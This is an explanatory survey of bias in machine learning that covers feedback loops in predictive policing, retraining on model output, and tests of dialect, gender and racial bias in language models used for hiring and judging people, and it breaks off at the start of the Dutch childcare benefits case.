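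Much less is known about large language models, which go through several stages of training. They first learn to predict text from an enormous collection, and developers then train them further on chosen examples and people's ratings of their answers. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias. They complain that no study has measured how imbalances in the data relate to bias in the finished model across the whole training process. Hall's experiments come closest to explaining when amplification happens, but they used simple classifiers.

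To show how little researchers can predict, Biderman and colleagues ask what share of women the training pictures should contain if a developer wants an image generator to match the labor statistics for each profession. Training on pictures with the same share as the statistics isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that reliably produces the desired result.

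## When predictions shape the data used next

A test for amplification compares a model's output with existing training data. Once people act on that output, their decisions can also change the data they collect next. A bank that uses a model to pick borrowers will later retrain it on how those borrowers repaid, but won't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Such feedback loops can worsen a bias, preserve it, or shrink it.

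### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on feedback loops and sorts the loops by what a decision changes. Its definition is slightly wider than the one used so far because it also covers decisions that change a person's features and so affect later predictions about that person, even if nobody retrains the model.

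| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it | Under-representation |
| Individual | What people are actually like | A news site recommends articles that shift a reader's opinions | Historical bias |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | A borrower's credit score rises after they repay a loan | Errors in features that differ by group |
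| Outcome | The outcome the model tries to predict | A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, which makes default more likely | Label bias |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender finds out about repayment only from people it lent to | Selective labels |

Pagan and colleagues group the sampling and model loops under "representation bias" and the feature and outcome loops under "measurement bias". Lending can involve all five loops at once.

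They also simulated each loop on an invented website with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users left if the site didn't recommend a certain item to them, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop, the site began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error disappeared as the site recorded what people clicked on. The feature loop kept collecting accurate information about the group the site had misjudged, while the sampling loop drove the less interested group away. The researchers chose the conditions, so the simulations show only that both results are possible.

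### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known example of a harmful loop is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published its algorithm, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same place, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared to be fairly even across the city, but two areas where most residents were non-white and poor had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Over 2011, the algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighborhoods at about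 twice the rate for white residents.

The algorithm inherited that disparity from the existing records without a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols hadn't yet changed them. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, not what had happened in Oakland.

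Some readers objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that it used crime reports, not arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, published Lum's replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. She also argued that even representative data would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the algorithm's predictions.

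### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a version of that last point. In their model, one police officer covers two areas, and an urn of colored balls stands for the crime records. Red balls are recorded crimes in area A and black balls are recorded crimes in area B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area with that color.
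2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same color.

The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas, but nobody records crime in the area without a patrol.

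If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each color, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 600 red and 400 black, the final share will almost certainly be between 55% and 65%. If A had 600 recorded crimes only because police used to patrol it more, it will keep getting about 60% of the patrols forever.

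The average final share equals the starting share, so this loop doesn't amplify the original bias on average, but it prevents the system from correcting that bias. An officer who chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two rates were equal.

**Unequal crime rates.** Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If r is the share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

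0.10 × r / (0.10 × r + 0.11 × (1 − r))

When half the balls in the urn are red, 47.6% of new balls are red, which matches A's true share of the crime (10/21). But adding balls in that proportion lowers the share of red balls in the urn, so the officer visits A less often. By the time red balls make up 47.6% of the urn, only 45.2% of new balls are red. The share of red balls therefore keeps falling below A's true share of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the system settles on area B with probability 1.

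This result concerns the very long run. If random variation averaged out, then with rates of 10% and 11%, the records would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before A's share fell from 50% to 10%. With rates of 10% and 20%, they would have to grow 45-fold.

Discarding old records can make the process much faster, because each new crime then counts for more. PredPol's algorithm trains only on recent data, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used the estimated rates of drug crime in the two parts of Oakland with the most police records. Based on those rates, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days its share moved toward 100%.

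### Why residents' reports don't fix the problem

Police also record crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is in the area. These reports add balls of both colors to the urn every day. A's share can no longer fall to zero, because its residents keep calling the police even if patrols stop.

The officer still adds discovered crimes only in the area he visits, however, so B continues to get more than its share. The system comes to rest when A's share of new balls equals its share of patrols. If x is that share, the two crime rates are a and b, and both kinds of record count equally, then

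x = (a·x + a) / (a·x + a + b·(1 − x) + b)

In each area's total, one term is for crimes the officer discovers, which depend on the share of patrols, and the other is for crimes residents report, which don't. Solving for x gives these long-run shares:

| Crime rates in A and B | Patrols to A, discovered crimes only | Patrols to A, both kinds of record | A's true share of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 0% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
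| 10% and 20% | 0% | 26.8% | 33.3% |

Residents' reports remove most of the error, especially when the areas are similar. But as Ensign and colleagues point out, forecasts are most useful to police when crime rates differ between areas.

Their correction is to throw away some of the discovered crimes. After the officer finds a crime, the system draws a second ball and adds the crime to the records only if the colors differ. Suppose the officer goes to A 90% of the time. The system then keeps 10% of the crimes he discovers in A and 90% of those he discovers in B:

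new red balls: 0.9 × 0.1 × crime rate in A

new black balls: 0.1 × 0.9 × crime rate in B

The patrol shares cancel out, so the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. Residents' reports don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went. A police department could apply the correction without access to the software's code, because it changes only the input data. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm in year-long simulations, the predictions stayed near the correct shares, though they were still noisy.

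Filtering by patrol frequency assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents everywhere are equally likely to report it. If officers search people more readily in one area, the filtering won't remove the resulting label bias. Lum and Isaac note that some communities are also less willing to call the police, partly because they trust them less.

### A field trial in Los Angeles

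Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomized trial to look for bias in practice. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, whose method the trial used. It took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, in which to spend their spare patrol time. The researchers randomly assigned either the algorithm or a police analyst to choose the day's boxes, and the officers didn't know which had chosen them.

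Over 510 test days, the racial make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of map. Total arrests didn't rise in any division. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

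This is useful evidence that switching from the analysts to this algorithm didn't immediately change who got arrested, but it is little evidence of whether either method was fair. If the analysts were already sending too many officers to Black and Latino neighborhoods and the algorithm did the same, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their analysis can't determine whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

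The design is even less suited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division alternated between the two kinds of map while adding to the same crime records, so a crime that officers recorded on one of the algorithm's days could influence the analyst's map the next day, and vice versa. Any loop would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison. To measure one, researchers would need to keep each area on a single method for a long time and see whether the areas' crime records diverged.

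The trial also used data for which the theory predicts a weak feedback loop. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. So the result doesn't contradict Ensign and colleagues, whose runaway case relies entirely on crimes that police discover. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be justified if a department uses the software with arrests, or with offenses that officers can choose not to pursue.

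The urn model leaves out the possibility that patrols prevent crime. An officer who deters crime will find less of it, which would weaken the feedback loop. The evidence that this happens is mixed. In Los Angeles, average patrol time in the boxes was associated with a 7.4% fall in crime on days when the algorithm chose the boxes and a 3.5% fall on days when analysts did, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell the two apart. The R Street Institute reports that a randomized trial of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

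### Models trained on model output

A police patrol affects which crimes enter the data, but an officer still has to find them. When a model writes the labels, its output goes directly into the data. For example, people may let software tag the photographs they post online, and developers may later collect those tags to train new software.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a dataset of pictures of female health workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, so the most accurate model labels them all as nurses. If the model labels an equal number of new pictures and these are added to the dataset, the share labeled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labeled a random two-thirds as nurses would be less accurate but would keep the share at 67%. The lending cut-off and the lottery differed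 in the same way.

They also worked out a limit on how far bias can grow when people keep adding labels of their own. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. If δ is the most bias that training can add to whatever is in the data, then

greatest total bias added = δ × (m + k) / m

Suppose each round of training adds up to 1 point of bias, and the model labels 80% of the new examples while people label the rest. In the worst case, the first model is off by 1 point. The next round carries over 80% of that and adds another point, for a total of 1.8. The following totals are 2.44 and 2.95, and they approach 5 points without passing it. If the model labels only half the new examples, the limit is 2 points. If people stop adding labels altogether, there is no limit.

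The formula holds only if δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. It also assumes that the things people photograph or write about stay the same over time. Taori and Hashimoto tested it in three settings:

- **Pictures of animals and objects.** Half the pictures showed dogs. After many rounds in which the model labeled 80% of the new examples, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. Its overall accuracy improved at the same time because the dataset was growing.
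- **Pictures of people doing things.** This was the collection that contained Zhao and colleagues' cooking pictures. In activities where most of the people were women, women made up 70% of the data and 90% of the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, or 95% when people labeled half the new pictures. Activities with mostly men became more male. With δ at about 20 points, the formula allowed the bias to reach 100%.
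- **Text.** A small language model finished sentences, some of them offensive. When it picked words at random according to their probability, with the least likely ones excluded, 14.5% of its output was toxic both before and after the loop. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the toxic share fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, though it was 23% in the original text. The loop had exaggerated the model's error, but in a harmless direction. The number of stray quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, more than doubled.

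Models that imitate the proportions in their data are therefore more stable than models that always give the most likely answer. But imitation preserves the proportions only on average. Suppose 1% of the people in a dataset belong to some group, and a model generates 100 new examples at random, each with a 1% chance of belonging to that group. There is a 37% chance that none of them will. If that happens, a successor trained only on those 100 examples can't reproduce the group.

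Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this loss of rare cases in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, published the same year, Sierra Wyllie, Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot found that training each new model on earlier models' output can reduce the representation of minority groups even when the original data are unbiased. Continuing to add data from people reduces this risk, as it does in Taori and Hashimoto's formula.

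Researchers have seldom tested whether remedies for bias still work after repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tried a remedy over several rounds, in a simulation or with real users. All but two were about systems that recommend items such as films or music. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, not fairness.

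### People who learn from a model

A model can also change its users' judgments, which may later become training data. Glickman and Sharot studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

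The network amplified the bias because only 63% of the answers it was trained on were correct. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias toward "more sad", its output was "more sad" every time.

Another 50 people then did the task alongside the first network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over the six blocks of trials with it, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising to 61.4% in the last block. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had picked up its general tendency and weren't just copying it.

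When the partner was another person, participants' answers didn't become significantly more biased. The researchers misled two more groups to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of knowing their source. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block. People who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI reached 54.6%. So both the network's stronger bias and people's trust in AI seem to have contributed.

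An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. When people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right, working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and by more in a follow-up with longer exposure. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to their starting performance.

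The last experiment used Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. They asked 100 people to choose which of six people, each with a different combination of race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

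These experiments test most of a feedback loop, but not the step that would complete it. In the face experiment, the researchers didn't train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first, so the results don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effect lasts. If it fades within hours, people would need regular contact with a biased model for their judgments to carry its bias into new data.

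## Rules a model follows that nobody wrote

Nobody programmed Glickman and Sharot's network to call faces sad too often. It arguably followed a rule of answering "more sad" when in doubt, though "following a rule" can mean several things.

A written rule is an instruction someone has written down, such as the 15-point penalty in Franglen's code. A represented rule is a generalization that a system stores and consults, whether or not anybody wrote it. A recruiter who believes that old people are bad with computers and applies that belief to each applicant is following a represented rule. An unwritten rule is a stable pattern of behavior that requires neither an instruction nor a stored belief, and it may or may not be represented in the model.

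### A stereotype that isn't in the code

Johnson (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that a program can treat people according to a stereotype it doesn't contain. Her example is k-nearest neighbors, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. The program stores labeled past cases and gives each new case the most common label among the k most similar ones. Johnson first uses the method to tell skis from snowboards by length and width, then to classify people as good or bad with computers by age.

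These invented records show how it works when k is 5:

| Age | 22 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 52 | 61 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with computers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The five people closest in age to a 68-year-old are 61, 66, 70, 73 and 78. Four of them are bad with computers, so the program labels the 68-year-old bad with computers too. Repeating the calculation for other ages shows that the program labels everyone aged 48 or under as good and everyone aged 49 or over as bad. The number 49 appears nowhere in the code or the records. This rule also exaggerates the trend in the records, where two of the six people over 49 are good with computers.

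The code only measures distances and counts votes, and it would work just as well on data about skis. If the records had listed the 61-year-old and the 66-year-old as good with computers, it would have labeled everyone that way.

Johnson calls a bias "truly implicit" when a system acts as if it held a stereotype that it doesn't represent. She thinks people can have such biases too. Suppose an academic hurries to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call because he believes that old people are bad with computers. A second academic might sincerely reject that belief and still do the same, because Jan resembles people she has had to help before. The second academic has no stereotyped belief to correct. Similarly, a developer can't remove a truly implicit bias by deleting a stereotype, because the system doesn't represent one. Deleting age may not help either if a proxy for age takes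 its place.

Johnson includes St George's among her examples of algorithmic bias, but it doesn't fit this part of her argument, because Franglen's code did contain the penalties. In her computer example, someone also contributed to the bias by choosing age as the only feature, but the example still proves that a biased program need not contain a stereotype. Large models may still contain some. Johnson thinks deep neural networks are unlikely to hold anything close to an explicit stereotype, but researchers can't settle that from a model's behavior alone.

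### Whether "rule" is only a metaphor

A critic could say that if nothing in the model represents a rule, calling its pattern a "rule" is a metaphor that makes a statistical regularity sound like a policy. Something can behave regularly without following a rule, as a river does when it flows along its bed. A person who follows a rule can break it by mistake and accept correction, whereas a model that departs from its usual pattern has only behaved differently. Any finite set of outputs also fits many possible rules.

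The critic is right that a pattern in a model's outputs doesn't show intent. But a 68-year-old whom the program turns away is no better off because the program has no opinion of old people. For that person, what matters is whether the pattern is dependable enough to do the work of a rule. Researchers can test this from the outside with three questions:

- **New cases.** Does the pattern hold for cases other than those in which researchers first noticed it?
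- **Irrelevant details.** Does it survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question or the order of two names?
- **Outcomes.** If only the trait in question changes, does the decision change?

Johnson's classifier passes easily. It gives an answer for any age, and age alone determines that answer because the classifier receives no other information. Language models are harder to test. Their answers vary with the wording of a prompt and partly by chance, so researchers can expect to find strong tendencies at best.

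### Judging people by their dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of such a tendency in language models. The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English, so that "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used about 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability that a model gave to various adjectives as the next word.

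For the paired texts, a trait's association with African American English is

association = average of log(probability after the African American English text ÷ probability after the Standard English text)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first text and 1% after the second, the natural log of the ratio of the probabilities is 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference on average.

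The team tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being the June 2023 version of GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the traits it linked to them most strongly were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. When GPT-4 had only a speaker's dialect to judge by, the strongest traits were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Across the models, the associations with dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans in a series of studies going back to 1933.

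The pattern also affected hypothetical decisions. The models linked speakers of Standard English with jobs such as professor and economist, and speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models preferred conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about real trials, but the gaps show that dialect alone can change a model's answer.

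To check whether the pattern depended on irrelevant details, Hofmann and colleagues also varied the prompts and tested eight features of the dialect separately, including "ain't" and words ending in "-in" instead of "-ing". Each feature produced negative associations, and texts with more of these features produced stronger associations. In further tests, they found that the models weren't simply reacting to errors or to dialects in general.

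The models in that study are now several generations old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs of tweets to test newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models still rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gaps grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet together, though not consistently in other versions of Llama.

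Telling the models which dialect they were reading increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier study by Hofmann's team, in which the models' open statements were more favorable than their hidden associations. But Hofmann's team named a racial group, while Kondapally's named a dialect, and developers may have trained models to be careful about the first and not the second. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found the same effect in German, where naming the dialect usually produced more bias than writing in it. When the models in that study had to make decisions about speakers, all but 3 of 120 combinations showed significant bias.

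The direction of dialect bias varies between models. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, found that Llama 3 8B linked African American English with both very good and very bad traits, and Standard English with neutral ones. The dialect pattern holds for new models and a second language, but knowing that a model has some dialect bias isn't enough to predict its form reliably.

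### Models that pass the obvious tests

GPT-4 did well on earlier tests of bias. When a question about two people didn't give enough information to choose between them, it correctly said so 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such tests were too obvious, so they adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

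A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two group names after each. For a test of gender and science, the score is

score = share of words paired with "girl" that are humanities + share of words paired with "boy" that are sciences − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" with seven, five of them sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it had to pair "black" or "white" with each of 16 words, eight pleasant and eight unpleasant. It put "white" after every pleasant word and "black" after every unpleasant one, for a score of 1.

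The second result probably overstates racial bias, because English uses "black" and "white" for bad and good in phrases that have nothing to do with race. The bias was smaller when the team used African names instead. Still, across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes involving race, gender, religion and health. The models showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names in this test, however, and they favored gay people.

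A second test measured bias in the models' decisions. For example, a model might write short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then assign one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. The models tended to give Ben the management workshop. Their decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than their word associations.

An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), tested how closely GPT-4's word associations were linked to its decisions. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list may have influenced its decision.

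How much bias a model shows depends heavily on the form of the question. When Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single profile and asked for a yes or no, most of the bias disappeared. For female students, the model was nearly as likely to recommend science as humanities. Kondapally's team likewise found more dialect bias in comparisons. How much this difference matters depends on the use. An employer who scores applicants one at a time may see little of a bias that would change the order of a ranked shortlist.

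In some models, whether reasoning is turned on matters at least as much. Reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before answering, which many newer models can do. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with 15 of the stereotypes, running each 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

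| Model | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that difference. For Claude, the researchers changed only the setting, and the score fell by about 70%. The word associations therefore pass the test of irrelevant details in only some models. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no stereotyped associations might be unable to recognize a stereotype, so a score of zero may not be the right goal.

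### Scoring 361,000 résumés

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested outcomes more directly by having GPT-3.5 score, from 0 to 100, about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They gave each applicant a name that suggested a sex and a race. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, so qualifications were equal on average across the groups.

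The table compares each group with white men. The last column is for a hypothetical employer that accepts everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

A test for race alone would barely have detected the penalty for Black men. Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than white applicants, because Black women's higher scores nearly canceled out Black men's lower scores.

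An and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data, and nearly always found effects in the same directions. The pattern also held when they added a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal opportunity statement, and in jobs with many or few women. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' later summary of the published study, covers five models from four companies. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower ones.

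Black men's average loss of 0.3 points is less like a fixed penalty than Franglen's 15 points. Scores were usually multiples of five, so GPT-3.5 may have taken five points off about 6% of Black men's résumés and nothing off the rest. The effects on hiring would also be too small to trigger the four-fifths rule. If 35% of white men passed, then 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women would, and the impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be 0.92. But a small difference can affect many people if many employers use the same models.

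Other hiring studies differ on which groups the models favor. In a study published by Brookings, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used language models to match résumés with jobs and found that the models favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests. *FAIRE* (2025), a set of tests for résumé scoring, found that Llama 3.3 70B gave lower scores to Asian and Black applicants, while GPT-4o favored Asian applicants, especially in information technology. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the effects of race and sex varied with the platform and the type of résumé.

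Some effect sizes in such studies look very large and need careful reading. A common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. A two-point difference gives a d of 0.2 if scores vary by about ten points, but a d of 2 if they vary by about one. Models often give nearly the same score repeatedly, so a modest difference can produce a very large d, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* acknowledges.

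Rozado (2026) reports in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* that models' choices between two candidates depend on the order in which the candidates appear as well as on gender. The order effect has nothing to do with social groups, but it means a model may follow a rule that no employer would adopt in writing, which is to favor an applicant for being listed in a particular place.

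### Biases that history can't explain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form preferences between fictional groups while making decisions. Models that only copied past inequality would have no such preferences, and they would rarely favor women in hiring.

Suppose workers from two groups succeed at a job equally often. A model hires one person from each, and by chance the first succeeds and the second fails. If it then keeps hiring from whichever group has the better record, it may never hire from the second group again, and so never collect the data that would show the groups are equal. The bias comes from the model's early choices, much as a police department learns little about crime in places it doesn't patrol. Li, Raymond and Bergman's exploring model avoided this by giving extra credit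 to applicants unlike those in its data.

Models also favor writing like their own. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than people did, which makes it less likely that those descriptions were simply better. If employers screen applications with such models, an applicant who writes without AI could be at a disadvantage.

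In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) use findings like these to argue that a model does more than mirror its training data, and conclude that cleaner data won't be enough. They are probably right about the remedy, but training data includes the examples and human ratings developers use in the later stages of training, as well as the original text. A preference for female applicants could come from those later stages without reflecting any past preference among employers. An and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias against women, but they didn't test this.

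The invented groups are a stronger counterexample, since no training data could have contained a stereotype about them. But the habit of sticking with an early success may still have come from training. The preference for AI-written text is harder to classify. It doesn't copy a prejudice against any historical group, but a model trained to produce a certain style may well rate that style highly.

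Larger models showed more bias in some of the studies Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite, but the evidence doesn't support their broader claim that bias grows with each new generation of models. Apsel and Jones's results suggest that reasoning has reduced at least one kind of bias in two of the four model families they tested.

### What safety training changes

Developers train models to avoid offensive statements, which seems to affect different biases differently and may remove them in some cases. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only on text produced sentences that favored the group called "we" and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

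Training sometimes changes the traits a model links to a group by name but not the traits it links to the group's dialect. Hofmann's team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which developers had also trained on people's ratings of model responses. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the traits linked to African Americans by name averaged −0.2 for GPT-3 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5. The traits linked to African American English averaged −1.1 for GPT-3 and −1.0 for GPT-3.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

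Barnhart and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, training one model, Llama 3 8B, on people's preferences by three different methods. None of the methods changed the dialect pattern much, while the openly stated associations shifted more easily. The results were similar with another model, Mistral. But in every model they examined, the traits most strongly linked to African Americans when the group was named were unfavorable on average, so the study doesn't support the idea that models always sound fair and are prejudiced only in less visible ways.

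Apsel and Jones's second experiment suggests why reasoning reduces some biases and not others. They used neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before "damage" or "illness". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations, as it should have if it weakened learned associations in general. It may instead help only where training has already taught the model to avoid a stereotype. That would also explain why reasoning had its largest effect on the link between race and guilt and hardly any on words for skin tone or body weight.

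Training that directly targets a hidden bias can reduce it, within limits. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap between their ratings on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it was given both versions side by side.

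## How a prediction becomes binding

The language models in the tests above mostly judged invented people, so nobody lost a job or went to prison because of the answers. A learned bias affects real cases only when an organization acts on a model's output. Three practices can turn an estimate into something close to a rule, even if nobody approves or notices the pattern behind it: an institution sets a threshold, its staff defer to the score, and other decision-makers reuse it.

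### Thresholds as policy

To act on a risk score of 0.3, someone has to choose how much risk is too much. That choice depends on how much each kind of mistake matters to them.

Suppose a benefits office can check an application before it pays. A check takes €100 of staff time and saves an average of €1,000 if the application turns out to be wrong. If the office counts only its own money, it should check whenever

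chance of error × €1,000 > €100

That covers every application with a risk above 10%. But a check also delays the money for families whose applications are correct. If the office treats each such delay as a harm worth €400, the condition becomes

chance of error × €1,000 > €100 + (1 − chance of error) × €400

The threshold rises to about 36%, although the model and its scores haven't changed. The change is a policy decision about how much trouble the office may cause honest families, but it appears in the software only as a number.

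An office can also set its threshold by how many applications its staff can check, for example the 100 riskiest each month. Whether staff check a family's application then depends partly on who else applied. If people start filling in the form more accurately, staff will still check 100 applications, but more of those will be correct.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which the tax office pays in advance and settles later. From 2013, the tax office's benefits department used a "risk classification model" to choose applications for extra checks. The best description of the model is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the report of a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

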